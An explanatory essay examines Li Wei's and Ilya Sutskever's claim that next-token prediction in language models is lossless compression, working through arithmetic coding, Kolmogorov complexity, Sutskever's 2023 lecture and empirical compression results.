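# Li Wei and Ilya Sutskever on compression as intelligence

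## Who Li Wei is, and how prediction becomes compression

Li Wei (李维) blogs in Chinese, under the pen name 立委 (Liwei), about language technology and large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He holds that when a model learns to predict the next word of a text, it is compressing the text without loss, and that compression amounts to understanding. He draws on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest possible description of some data, and on talks by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* covers Sutskever's lecture on learning as compression.

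That makes two claims, and someone can accept one and reject the other. Mathematics and engineering can settle whether next-token prediction is lossless compression, by showing whether the predictions yield a shorter file from which the exact text can be recovered. Whether compression amounts to understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means, and also on the direction of the inference. *Lossless data compression by large models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that better understanding implies better compression. Li Wei's claim also requires the converse, that whatever compresses well understands. Ming Li, one of the paper's co-authors, is a different person from Li Wei.

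A lossless encoding is a shorter version from which one can restore the original exactly, while a lossy encoding permanently discards part of the original. ngrok's *Compression is prediction* (2026), an introduction for programmers, gives the example of web developers who "minify" their code by deleting comments and shortening variable names to single letters. The program still runs as before, but nobody can recover the comments from the smaller file, so minification is a lossy encoding of the original text.

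### From probabilities to bits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. Training runs the model over a lot of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to give the actual next token a higher probability. The usual penalty for one token, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

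The same formula gives the number of bits needed to store the token. Suppose a code gives each token its own string of bits, called a codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one ends. Choosing "0" as a codeword then uses up every string that starts with 0, which is half of all possible strings. Choosing "10" uses up a quarter, and in general a codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2^−L. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so short codewords are limited, and a good code assigns them to common tokens. The average length is smallest when each token's share equals its probability. Setting 2^−L = p gives L = −log₂ p.

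Four tokens that occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can be encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111, which averages 1.75 bits per token. A code that ignored the probabilities would need 2 bits for each. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that the probabilities set a minimum average length for any lossless code, which in this example is 1.75 bits. *Meet LLMc* (2025), from the University of Washington, starts from this result and describes a text compressor built on a language model.

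A model with the wrong probabilities uses more bits than necessary to encode a text. If the four tokens occur at the rates above and a model gives each of them a probability of 1/4, the encoding takes 2 bits per token, a quarter of a bit more than necessary. Training can't lower the minimum of 1.75 bits, which depends only on the text, but it can lower the excess, so reducing the loss is the same as shortening the encoding.

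For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 as they arrive, encoding them takes 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, or 7 in all. If the model instead gave every token in a 16-token vocabulary the same probability, 1/16, it would need 4 bits per token, or 16 for the text. The 7-bit total also matches the probability of the whole text, because the four probabilities multiply to 1/128, or 2^−7. Raising the third probability from 1/8 to 1/4 would make the encoding one bit shorter.

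So the training loss, summed over a text, is a code length. Training software usually takes natural logarithms and reports an average per token. The total in bits is that average divided by 0.693 and multiplied by the number of tokens. An average loss of 2.0 over a thousand tokens comes to about 2,885 bits, or roughly 360 bytes.

### From a code length to a file

Producing an actual file takes a procedure as well as a code length, and Shannon had a simple one. Jian Li's lecture slides at Tsinghua University trace the link between prediction and coding to Shannon's 1951 work, which used guessing games to estimate how much information English carries. A person guesses the next letter of a hidden passage until the guess is right, and the experimenter writes down the number of guesses, which is usually 1. Shannon pointed out that an identical twin who made the same guesses in the same order could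 rebuild the passage from these numbers alone.

LLMc, the compressor from the University of Washington, uses a language model in place of the twin. The model ranks the possible next tokens by probability at each position, and the program stores the rank of the true one. The true token is usually among the top few, so the file consists mostly of small numbers, which take little space. But storing only the rank discards the probability the model assigned. The program stores a 1 for a first-place token whether its probability is 0.99 or 0.3, although the ideal code length is about a hundredth of a bit in the first case and nearly two bits in the second.

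Arithmetic coding uses the model's full probabilities and comes within a couple of bits of the ideal length for an entire text. It represents the text as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the whole interval and divides it into one slice for each token in the vocabulary, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, divides that slice according to the model's next prediction, and repeats this until the text ends.

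To illustrate the procedure, suppose the text is "the cat sleeps" and the vocabulary contains just those three words. The model gives "the", "cat" and "sleeps" probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at the start; 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 after "the"; and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 after "the cat".

| Text so far | Slice for "the" | Slice for "cat" | Slice for "sleeps" | Slice kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 |
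| the | 0 to 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.6 | 0.06 to 0.48 |
| the cat | 0.06 to 0.102 | 0.102 to 0.144 | 0.144 to 0.48 | 0.144 to 0.48 |

The last slice is 0.336 wide, which is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, the model's probability for the whole text. The text's ideal code length is −log₂ 0.336, or about 1.57 bits. Any number inside the slice identifies the text, so the encoder picks one with a short binary form. Here it can pick one quarter, which is 0.01 in binary, and the file holds the two digits 01. More likely texts end in wider slices, and a wide slice contains a number with few digits.

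The decoder starts with 01, which represents 0.25, and runs the same model with no preceding text. It divides the interval as in the first row, and 0.25 falls in the slice for "the". It then runs the model with "the" as context, which gives the second row, where 0.25 falls in the slice for "cat". Running the model with "the cat" as context gives the third row, where 0.25 falls in the slice for "sleeps". The decoder stops there because the file includes the length of the text or, in other versions, because the vocabulary includes a token that marks the end.

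Next-token prediction suits compression because the model's probabilities depend only on earlier tokens, which the decoder has already recovered by the time it decodes the next one.

The decoder does need the same model, though. Suppose its model gave "the" a probability of 0.5 after "the", instead of 0.1. The slice for "the" in the second row would then run from 0 to 0.3, the number 0.25 would land in it, and the output would begin "the the". Every later prediction would start from the wrong context, so the error would spread through the rest of the text. Much smaller differences can also put the stored number in the wrong slice, and the same model can produce slightly different probabilities on two computers if they add up numbers in a different order. LLMc therefore has to run its model deterministically, with identical results in compression and decompression.

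Giving each token its own codeword wastes space because a codeword must be a whole number of bits. A token with probability 0.99 should ideally take 0.0145 bits, but the shortest codeword is one bit long, so a hundred such tokens take 100 bits instead of 1.45. Arithmetic coding avoids most of this waste by rounding only once, at the end of the sequence. This matters a good deal for language models because so many of their predictions are nearly certain.

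### Kolmogorov complexity

All of these code lengths depend on the model. The same four tokens take 7 bits with one set of predictions and 16 with another. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a measure that doesn't require choosing a model. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. In his slides, Jian Li counts it as an advantage over Shannon's theory that one needn't know the probability distribution the data came from.

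The Python program print("1"*1000000) outputs a string of a million 1s and is 18 characters, or 144 bits, long. For a million coin tosses recorded as binary digits, the best available program is almost certainly one that contains the whole string and prints it. This is because there are 2^1,000,000 binary strings of that length but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million can shrink by more than 20 bits. A summary of Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin's textbook *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* states near its start that most strings are incompressible.

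A third case is the first million binary digits of π. They look like coin tosses in the usual statistical tests, and a predictor based on digit frequencies would give each digit a probability of about 1/2 and need about a million bits to encode them. Yet a short program computes them all. K(x) reflects any regularity that a program can exploit, including ones that a given predictor misses.

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. If x is the million coin tosses and y is the same tosses in reverse order, K(y) is about a million bits, but K(y|x) is tiny because the program only has to reverse x. If y is instead a million new tosses, x doesn't help, and K(y|x) is about as large as K(y). The difference between K(y) and K(y|x) measures how much x shortens the description of y.

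Both definitions leave the programming language unspecified. A string may have a shorter program in Python than in C. But a C programmer can always write a Python interpreter in C, put it in front of the Python program and run the two together. So any string's complexity in C is at most its complexity in Python plus the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in the other direction. The two values of K therefore never differ by more than a constant, which depends on the pair of languages and not on the string. This makes K a meaningful measure for large bodies of data but close to meaningless for small ones. A constant of 100,000 bits hardly matters for a trillion bits of text, but it is far larger than a single sentence, and one could even design a language in which that sentence has a one-bit program.

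Worse, no program can compute K. The obvious method is to run every program, from the shortest up, until one prints x, but some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. So even after a short program has run for a year, we may not be able to tell whether it will ever print x.

We can also prove by contradiction that no program computes K. Suppose one did. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. Such a string exists by the counting argument, so the search ends. The second program needs the code for K plus a few lines, perhaps 10,000 bits altogether. (If it needs more, we can raise the million-bit threshold.) This 10,000-bit program would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

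The length of any program that prints x is still an upper bound on K(x). More computing time can lower this bound by finding shorter programs, although in general nobody can tell when the bound equals K(x). Wan (2025), in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws*, applies this to language models. One type of law describes how models improve with more parameters, data and training computation, and the other describes how they improve with more computation when answering. Wan treats both kinds of scaling as ways of approximating conditional Kolmogorov complexity more closely by running for more steps.

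A language model with an arithmetic coder gives an upper bound on K(text). The compressed file, the decoder and the model together form a program that outputs the text, so their combined length can't be less than K(text). *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* likewise interprets a language model's compression as a two-part code, in which one part describes the model and the other describes the data with the model's help. If the decoder already has the model, the relevant quantity is the conditional complexity K(text|model), and the summed training loss is an upper bound on it, give or take a small constant for the decoding program. In general, nobody can compute how far the bound lies above the true value.

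## Sutskever's theory and Li Wei's reading of it

Sutskever set out his theory most fully in "An Observation on Generalization", a lecture at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley in August 2023. No post by Li Wei was available to show how he reads the theory, so the argument below is Sutskever's alone. The Decoder reported that Sutskever couldn't talk about much of OpenAI's research at the time, so he returned to ideas he had formed there around 2016. He wanted to explain why a system that learns only to predict raw data should get better at anything else.

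### The guarantee for supervised learning

In supervised learning, the training data come with correct answers, or labels, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Sutskever began with a standard result about this kind of learning. If a model makes few errors on its training data, and has fewer degrees of freedom than there are training examples, it will also make few errors on new data from the same source.

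The proof is short. For a single function chosen in advance, the chance that its error rate on n random examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). But training chooses among many functions, and one of them may do well on the examples by luck. With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them looks that much better than it is can be at most N times as large. A function with b bits of parameters is one of N = 2^b. Setting the total chance to δ and solving for ε gives

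ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 1,000 bits of parameters, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, ε is about 0.06, so the true error rate is almost certainly at most six percentage points above the training error. With only 1,000 examples, ε is 0.59 and the result is nearly useless.

Textbooks usually prove a more complicated version that uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is. Sutskever said the VC dimension's only purpose was to handle parameters with infinite precision, which no computer has. He perhaps made supervised learning sound more settled than it is. Large networks often have far more bits of parameters than training examples, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for them, yet many do well on new data.

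Unsupervised learning uses data without labels. Researchers might train a model to predict the next word or restore a damaged picture, in the hope that it will become good at translating or classifying. Such methods go back at least to the Boltzmann machines of the 1980s, an early kind of neural network, and for a long time they worked poorly. By 2023 they worked very well, but Sutskever had seen no satisfying mathematical account of why improving on one objective should help with another. Saying that the model learns the structure of its inputs isn't enough, because a theory has to allow for uniformly random data, which have no structure and so can't help with any task.

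### Matching two datasets

Sutskever's first example was a form of unsupervised learning that has to work. Suppose X is a large collection of English sentences and Y a large collection of French ones, and neither contains translations of the other. We look for a function F that gives the English sentences the same distribution as the French ones. A function that mistranslated words would produce combinations that French speakers never use. Because sentences are long and varied, matching the distribution rules out nearly all functions, and Sutskever argued that it might almost determine F. He arrived at this idea, called distribution matching, independently in 2015.

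It also covers substitution ciphers, which replace each letter of the alphabet with another. A key is one of 26! arrangements of the alphabet, about 4 × 10^26, so it takes 88 bits to specify. A letter would carry 4.7 bits if all strings of letters were equally likely, but in English it carries only about 1.5. Each letter of the coded message therefore supplies about 3.2 bits of evidence about the key, and after about 28 letters, probably only one key turns the message into English. The codebreaker never needs to see a coded message next to its solution. But if all 26 letters were equally common and independent of one another, every key would fit equally well, however long the message.

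Sutskever found this setup a little artificial, because most machine learning doesn't involve two datasets with a simple function between them. He moved on to compression to get a more general theory.

### Compressing two datasets together

Sutskever took it as well known that every predictor corresponds to a compressor and the reverse, and said only that he found compression the more intuitive way to think about unsupervised learning. Suppose we join two files, X and Y, end to end and compress the result. A good enough compressor will use patterns in X to shorten its encoding of Y. If C(X) is the length of the compressed version of X, then

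C(XY) ≤ C(X) + C(Y) + a small constant.

The amount saved by compressing the files together measures how much of their shared structure the compressor can use. For an ideal compressor, the saving is the algorithmic mutual information of X and Y.

A better compressor can save much more space. Let X be a million random bytes and Y an exact copy. Given X followed by Y, an ideal compressor would store X once with an instruction to repeat it. The common program gzip looks for repetitions only within the last 32 kilobytes, so it would miss the copy and produce a file of about two million bytes.

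In Sutskever's theory, X is the unlabelled data and Y is the task we care about. X might be ten million product reviews, and Y a thousand more that people have marked as positive or negative. We only want to predict the labels, so we can give the compressor the text of those thousand reviews for free and count the bits it needs for the labels. Guessing at random takes one bit per label, or 1,000 in all. Suppose that a compressor gets this down to 600 bits by learning from the labelled reviews alone, and to 200 if it can also use X, where it can learn which expressions go with praise and which with complaints. (These figures are invented.)

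Those 200 bits also measure generalization, which is performance on cases outside the training data. If the compressor works through the labels one at a time, it has to give each label a probability before seeing it, as in arithmetic coding. An average of 0.2 bits per label means it typically gave the correct label a probability of about 87% before learning from it.

Distribution matching is then a special case. If a simple function turns X into something distributed like Y, a good compressor can save bits by finding that function.

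### Regret and the ideal compressor

Sutskever used "regret" to mean the help that an algorithm fails to get from X. In the example, if the best possible method could encode the labels in 180 bits with access to X, a method that takes 200 has a regret of 20 bits. If X is instead ten million strings of random letters, the best method still needs 600 bits, and one that takes 610 has a regret of only 10, although X has been no help. Someone with a low-regret algorithm may still do badly at the task, but they can, as Sutskever put it, "sleep happily at night", because nobody else could have got much more out of the same unlabelled data.

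The ideal is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that makes Y from X. No compressor C can beat it by much, because C's decompressor and compressed file together form such a program:

K(Y|X) ≤ C(Y|X) + K(C) + a constant,

where C(Y|X) is the length of the file that C produces with access to X, and K(C) is the length of the shortest program for its decompressor. This only matters if Y is large. For our thousand labels, a decompressor of 10,000 bits would make the right-hand side ten times longer than a plain list of the labels.

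A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure regret, because K is uncomputable. *Ilya Sutskever*, a set of bilingual notes on the lecture, presents compression as a foundation for unsupervised learning analogous to the guarantees for supervised learning. But an engineer can check the conditions of the supervised guarantee by counting the training errors, the examples and the bits of parameters, and has no comparable way to check whether a method has low regret. Even if we knew that it did, we would know only how the method compares with the best one, not how many errors it makes.

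K(Y|X) assumes a program that can consult all of X while it works on Y, but Sutskever said in 2023 that machine learning had no truly good way to condition on a huge dataset and could only train on it. He claimed that compressing X and Y together does just as well, and left out the proof because it was harder than the others.

One half of that proof is easy. The shortest program for X, followed by the shortest program that makes Y from X, outputs both, so K(X,Y) is at most K(X) + K(Y|X) plus a few bits to mark where the first program ends. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved the other half, that no program for both can be shorter than this by more than a term that grows with the logarithm of the data's length. For a trillion bits of data, that logarithm is about 40. Adding Y to X therefore lengthens an ideal compressor's output by almost exactly K(Y|X) bits.

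Joint compression is also easy with a neural network. The training loss is a sum over examples, so compressing two datasets together just means putting both in the training set.

### Training as a search for programs

To connect this ideal to real systems, Sutskever compared a neural network to a small computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps. The parameters are its program. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Sutskever described this as a search over programs, and suggested that larger networks come closer to the Kolmogorov compressor and so have less regret, which may be why they work better.

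Wan draws the same comparison more formally. A neural network that runs with finite precision on an ordinary computer is equivalent to a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that always halts. Training then amounts to finding a particular Turing machine. This is correct, but Sutskever's theory also requires training to find a program that compresses the data nearly as well as possible.

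Gradient descent can fail to find very short programs. Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, and its label says whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. The rule takes only 100 bits to write down, one for each position, so an ideal compressor would find it and shrink any number of labels to little more than 100 bits. Ordinary algebra can recover the rule from slightly more than 100 examples. But a guess that is wrong about just one position predicts the labels no better than a coin toss. Gradient descent needs partly right guesses to have a lower loss than wrong ones, and here they don't, so it fails in practice when there are many secret positions.

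Natural data are probably easier to learn than this. If a model learns a few facts about French grammar, its predictions improve a little, and it can build on them. So gradient descent may come close to the ideal for language while failing at codes and puzzles, but we can't tell from Kolmogorov complexity which kinds of data are easy in this way. Sutskever called it a miracle that we can train these small computers with gradient descent at all.

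He used a similar argument to explain why researchers find it hard to invent better network designs. An old design can usually imitate a new one with little overhead, so the new one is only slightly better. The transformer, the design behind GPT models, was an exception. The recurrent networks before it processed text one step at a time and had to fit everything they had read into a hidden state of fixed size. Sutskever speculated that a recurrent network with a much larger hidden state might have matched the transformer.

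An audience member pointed out another difference between training and the ideal, which is also discussed in a forum post about the lecture, *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* The order of the data makes almost no difference to Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can swap two datasets after producing them, but it does make a difference in training. A network that trains on French and then on English may end up with worse French than one that trains in the opposite order, because later changes to the parameters overwrite earlier ones. Shuffling the data reduces the problem, but the result still depends on the path training took as well as on the data.

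### Image GPT

Sutskever admitted that one can explain GPT models without the theory, though they might look like obvious evidence for it. A model that has learned the statistics of internet text will tend to continue whatever pattern a document contains, including a series of questions with answers. He therefore offered as evidence an experiment with pictures, which OpenAI published in 2020 as image GPT.

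The researchers shrank each picture to at most 64 by 64 pixels, reduced its colours to a palette of 512, and laid out the pixels row by row in one sequence. They trained a transformer to predict each pixel from the ones before it, without any labels. Then they froze the network and used labelled pictures to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers that one of the network's middle layers computes for each picture. The probe only computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum, so a good score means that the numbers already largely separate the classes.

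Networks that predicted pixels better also gave better probe results. On CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, a linear probe classified 96.3% of them correctly, and further training of the whole network on the labels raised this to 99%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a probe on the largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters, reached 72.0%. SimCLR, a rival unsupervised method, reached 76.5% with a much smaller network and higher-resolution pictures.

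This supports Sutskever's central prediction, since a model that had only learned to predict pixels was good at recognizing objects. The comparison with SimCLR complicates it, though, because SimCLR learns useful features without predicting pixels. It learns to match two altered copies of a picture, with different cropping and colours, and so learns to ignore much of the detail that a lossless compressor must store. Learning to compress pictures may be enough to produce useful features, but it isn't necessary, and in 2020 it took more compute than SimCLR.

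Sutskever also said that his theory doesn't explain why a linear probe works. K(Y|X) allows a program to do any amount of computation to get the labels out of what it has learned. We could scramble the network's internal numbers with a short reversible program, and the code length would hardly change because another short program could unscramble them. But the linear probe would probably fail. So compression can account for the information being somewhere in the network, but not for why a weighted sum can read it out. Sutskever said that models that predict the next pixel seemed to have better linear features than BERT-style models, which fill in hidden parts of the input, but he could only guess why.

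### Predicting text and modelling its causes

The lecture was about performance on tasks and didn't define understanding. Sutskever had come closer to that subject in other conversations. In October 2022 he was the guest on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), which was about the connection between prediction and comprehension. In March 2023 he discussed the same connection on stage with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* (Miessler, 2026) cites the conversation with Huang to support the view that language models build an internal model of the world.

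Sutskever argued to Huang that to compress people's writing really well, a network has to represent the process that produced it, since people write about events, plans and feelings. He granted that a language model may seem to learn only statistical correlations between words.

Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and begins to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argued that a model that predicts it well must have followed the story and worked out who did it.

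A model could also predict the culprit's name because the novel or a summary of it was in the training data, or because it has learned that the first suspect in such novels is rarely guilty. A fair test would need a new story whose solution follows from the clues rather than from the conventions of the genre.

It is also unclear how strongly training favours solving the mystery. With eight equally likely suspects, encoding the name takes 3 bits, so even a perfect solution saves only 3 bits, while a novel of 100,000 tokens at 3 bits each takes 300,000. A model could therefore compress the book almost as well as possible without working out who did it. In Sutskever's favour, the skills needed to solve the mystery, such as keeping track of who was where and who is lying, also help to predict many other words in this novel and in others, so the total saving could be much larger. Still, the argument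 is most convincing for a model close to the ideal, and we can't tell from a good average loss whether a model has learned these skills.

*Simplicity Hidden in Complexity*, a textbook chapter on compression, describes a smaller but real case from 2017. OpenAI researchers, including Sutskever, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found that one of its units tracked whether the review was positive or negative, though they hadn't given it any sentiment labels. Tracking this would help with prediction, since after "I bought this for my son and he", an angry review and a happy one will probably continue differently. The chapter concludes that predicting the next character forces a model to encode sentiment. The experiment showed that one network did encode it, but the chapter's conclusion also requires evidence that networks can't predict reviews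 equally well without doing so.

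## Whether a language model compresses text without loss

Li Wei's claim that next-token prediction is lossless compression holds for a language model paired with an arithmetic coder. Bad predictions make the compressed file longer, but the pair can still restore the text exactly as long as the model never gives the actual next token a probability of zero.

### Tests of lossless compression

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested this on a gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, photographs, recorded speech and random data. They used Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, with up to 70 billion. The models could process only short passages, so the researchers cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each separately. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original, not counting the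 size of the model. Its figures for gzip and LZMA2, the method behind 7-Zip, come from compressing whole files, which gave those two an advantage.

| Data | gzip | LZMA2 | Llama 2 (7B) | Chinchilla (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.3 | 23.0 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Images | 70.7 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Speech | 36.4 | 29.9 | 23.1 | 21.0 |
| Random data | 100.0 | 100.0 | 103.2 | 100.8 |

The Wikipedia results may be partly due to memorization, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Memorization is less likely to explain the results for images and speech, because the models had trained mainly on text. They apparently picked up the statistics of each piece as they processed it.

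Li and colleagues used a newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and trained it a little further on texts from the field they wanted to compress. It compressed a collection of medical texts to 9.06% of their size and a collection of legal texts to 4.90%. The best conventional program they tried, zpaq, compressed them to 25.11% and 15.94%. Most of the gain over zpaq came from the original model, which reached 9.08% and 5.86% without the extra training. In a separate test, zpaq compressed the medical texts to 18.94% when they were treated as a single file, so the model's advantage on those texts is closer to a factor of two than three.

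Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Understanding is Compression*, an earlier version of the same work, that their method went far past the Shannon entropy bound. No lossless code can do that on average if the bound comes from the true probabilities of the text. Their method instead beat compressors that use simpler statistics.

Language models predict text even more easily when a language model wrote it. *Lossless Compression of Large Language Model-Generated Text via Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that they can compress such text by a factor of more than 20, compared with about 3 for gzip.

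The main practical drawback is speed. Li and colleagues needed 51 minutes to encode the medical texts, compared with less than 5 for zpaq, and 144 hours to encode a video clip that the standard H.264 format handled in 7 seconds. They didn't time decoding. LLMc, the University of Washington compressor, beats ZIP and LZMA on Wikipedia, stories and scientific abstracts, but it is also slower and works only on natural language. It has to split long texts into chunks because the model's computation grows with the square of the text's length.

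Smaller models and better engineering make compression faster. Adams (2026) reports making text about seven times smaller at up to 181 kilobytes per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. At that speed a gigabyte takes an hour and a half. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a model with only 169 million parameters and processes up to a megabyte per second on a consumer graphics card. It shrinks the same gigabyte of Wikipedia to 135 megabytes. It also gets identical results from the model on different hardware, so a file compressed on one computer can be decompressed on another.

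### What the weights lose

People who call language models lossy usually mean the weights, or parameters. Conklin's essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression* describes tens of terabytes of training text and a model measured in gigabytes. Suppose a model with 14 gigabytes of weights could compress 10 terabytes of training text to a tenth of its size. The compressed file would take up a terabyte, about 70 times as much as the weights, so the weights can't contain the whole text. They may still contain parts of it, and models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially ones that occurred many times in training.

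The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known version of this argument. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a Xerox photocopier that saved space by storing similar-looking patches of an image only once. When a German company copied a floor plan, the copy was sharp, but three rooms of different sizes were each labelled as 14.13 square metres. Chiang thought that a chatbot's hallucinations, its confident false statements, arise in the same way, when it fills in details lost in compression.

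Chiang also wrote that a lossless ChatGPT would always answer with exact quotations from web pages. This doesn't follow, because the same Llama 2 weights can be used to generate new sentences by sampling from the model's predictions and to restore an exact text from a compressed file.

A week later, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog *Computational Complexity*, suggested a different comparison, in which training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generating text puts some randomness back. With arithmetic coding, we can add randomness quite literally. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of three words, the decoder turned the number 0.25 into "the cat sleeps". If we give it a random number between 0 and 1 instead, it produces each text with the probability the model assigns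 to it. A chatbot that samples its words is in effect a decoder running on random digits, whereas a compressed file contains the digits that lead back to one particular text.

Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University, defended Chiang's comparison by applying it to probability distributions. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, Cho counts any mismatch between the distribution of the original data and the compressed one as loss. A language model has such a mismatch because it gives some probability to sentences that weren't in its training set, and Cho points out that generalization depends on this. A model that matched its training set perfectly could only repeat it. Cho's definition doesn't conflict with the lossless results, since he says it is of little use for working out how many bits a particular text needs.

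*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* uses its two-part code for the model and the data to work out which details go missing. To use invented figures, suppose storing a fact takes 50 bits of a model's capacity and saves 10 bits each time the fact comes up. A fact that comes up a thousand times saves 10,000 bits, while one that comes up twice saves 20 and isn't worth storing. Grammar helps with nearly every sentence, so a good compressor with limited capacity learns grammar first, then common facts, then rarer ones.

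The paper also bounds how quickly the avoidable part of the loss shrinks with more data, assuming that a few facts are very common and most are rare. With N training sentences, the part due to grammar falls roughly as 1/N and the part due to facts as 1/N^(1−α), where α depends on how the facts' frequencies are spread. The researchers estimate that α is about 0.7 for real web text. At that value, ten times as much data would cut the part due to grammar to a tenth, but the part due to facts only to about half.

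To test the theory, they trained small models on synthetic descriptions of people, some of whom appeared much more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently got wrong the facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made through the data. Larger models learned rarer facts. Models trained on real web pages showed a similar cutoff on PopQA, a question set that covers many obscure subjects, although there they had to estimate each fact's frequency from its popularity.

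This gives Chiang's explanation of hallucination a mechanism. If a model never learned where a minor poet was born, the compressed file can supply the town in perhaps 10 or 15 bits. A chatbot has no such file, so it picks a town from its probabilities and puts it into a sentence whose grammar it has already learned. But limited capacity is only one cause of hallucination. Training data can also be wrong or out of date, and limited capacity doesn't explain why a model names a town instead of outputting "I don't know."

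Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for loss inside the network. They estimated how much information the network's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, contain about the tokens it has read (complexity) and about the tokens that come next (expressivity). The ratio of expressivity to complexity approaches 1 when the network keeps only what helps with prediction.

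They followed OLMo2, an open model whose developers released saved copies from throughout its training. In the version with 7 billion parameters, expressivity rose early, and then complexity fell as the loss levelled off. The version with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but compressed little afterwards. Across 47 open models, the score had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, while expressivity alone had almost none (0.08).

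This is fairly good evidence that training makes networks discard detail, though the correlation doesn't establish that discarding it improves performance. The estimates also cover at most four tokens of context, and most use single tokens, so they provide little evidence about how much of a long passage a network retains. Conklin and colleagues distinguish their subject from the experiments of Delétang and colleagues. A network can discard most of the detail in the text it has just processed and still work in a lossless compressor, because the decoder keeps the text it has already decoded and doesn't need to recover it from the network.

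### The cost of storing the model

The percentages in the table above don't include the model, which the decoder also needs. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues added this to the compressed size of one gigabyte of Wikipedia, Llama 2's result went from 8.9% of the original size to 1,408.9%. They found that ordinary compression programs shrink the weights only slightly.

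The model's size matters less when there is more text. If a model compresses T gigabytes to 10% of their size, the total is 14 + 0.1T gigabytes, which is smaller than T only if T is more than about 15.6. The model would need about 63 gigabytes of text to beat gzip, which compresses to 32.3%, and about 108 to beat LZMA2, which compresses to 23%.

A small model can need much less data before it saves more space than its weights take up. Delétang and colleagues trained one with 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. It compressed the whole file to 17.0% of its original size, or 17.7% with its weights included, which is clearly better than LZMA2. For each amount of data they found a best model size, beyond which the extra weights take up more space than they save.

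*Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about whether a model's weights should count toward the compressed size. If they don't count, anyone could cheat by hiding the text in the decompressor and sending a one-bit file. But two people who already have Llama 2 don't need to send it to each other, just as nobody attaches a copy of gzip to every gzip file. Each side is right about a different quantity, because the weights must be included in a bound on K(text) but not in one on K(text|model).

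### Training in step

The sender and the receiver can account for the model without transmitting its weights if each trains a copy of it on the text as it arrives, a method known as prequential or online coding. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob, who first agree on the network's design, the random seed that sets its initial weights, and the training procedure.

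Alice encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network's predictions, which are poor, so the code is long. Bob has the same untrained network and can decode it. Both then train on that batch in exactly the same way and end up with identical networks. Alice uses the improved predictions to encode the second batch, Bob decodes it, and they continue until he has the whole text. By then he also has the trained model, although Alice never sent its weights.

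The text's total code length is the sum of −log₂ p over all tokens, where p is the probability the network gave each token before training on it. This equals the training loss summed over a single pass through the data. If Alice and Bob train on old batches again, that loss doesn't count, because Bob already has the text. They also have to count the length of the training program. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) gives an upper bound of the source code's length plus that of the libraries and other software needed to run it. This bound doesn't grow with the number of weights.

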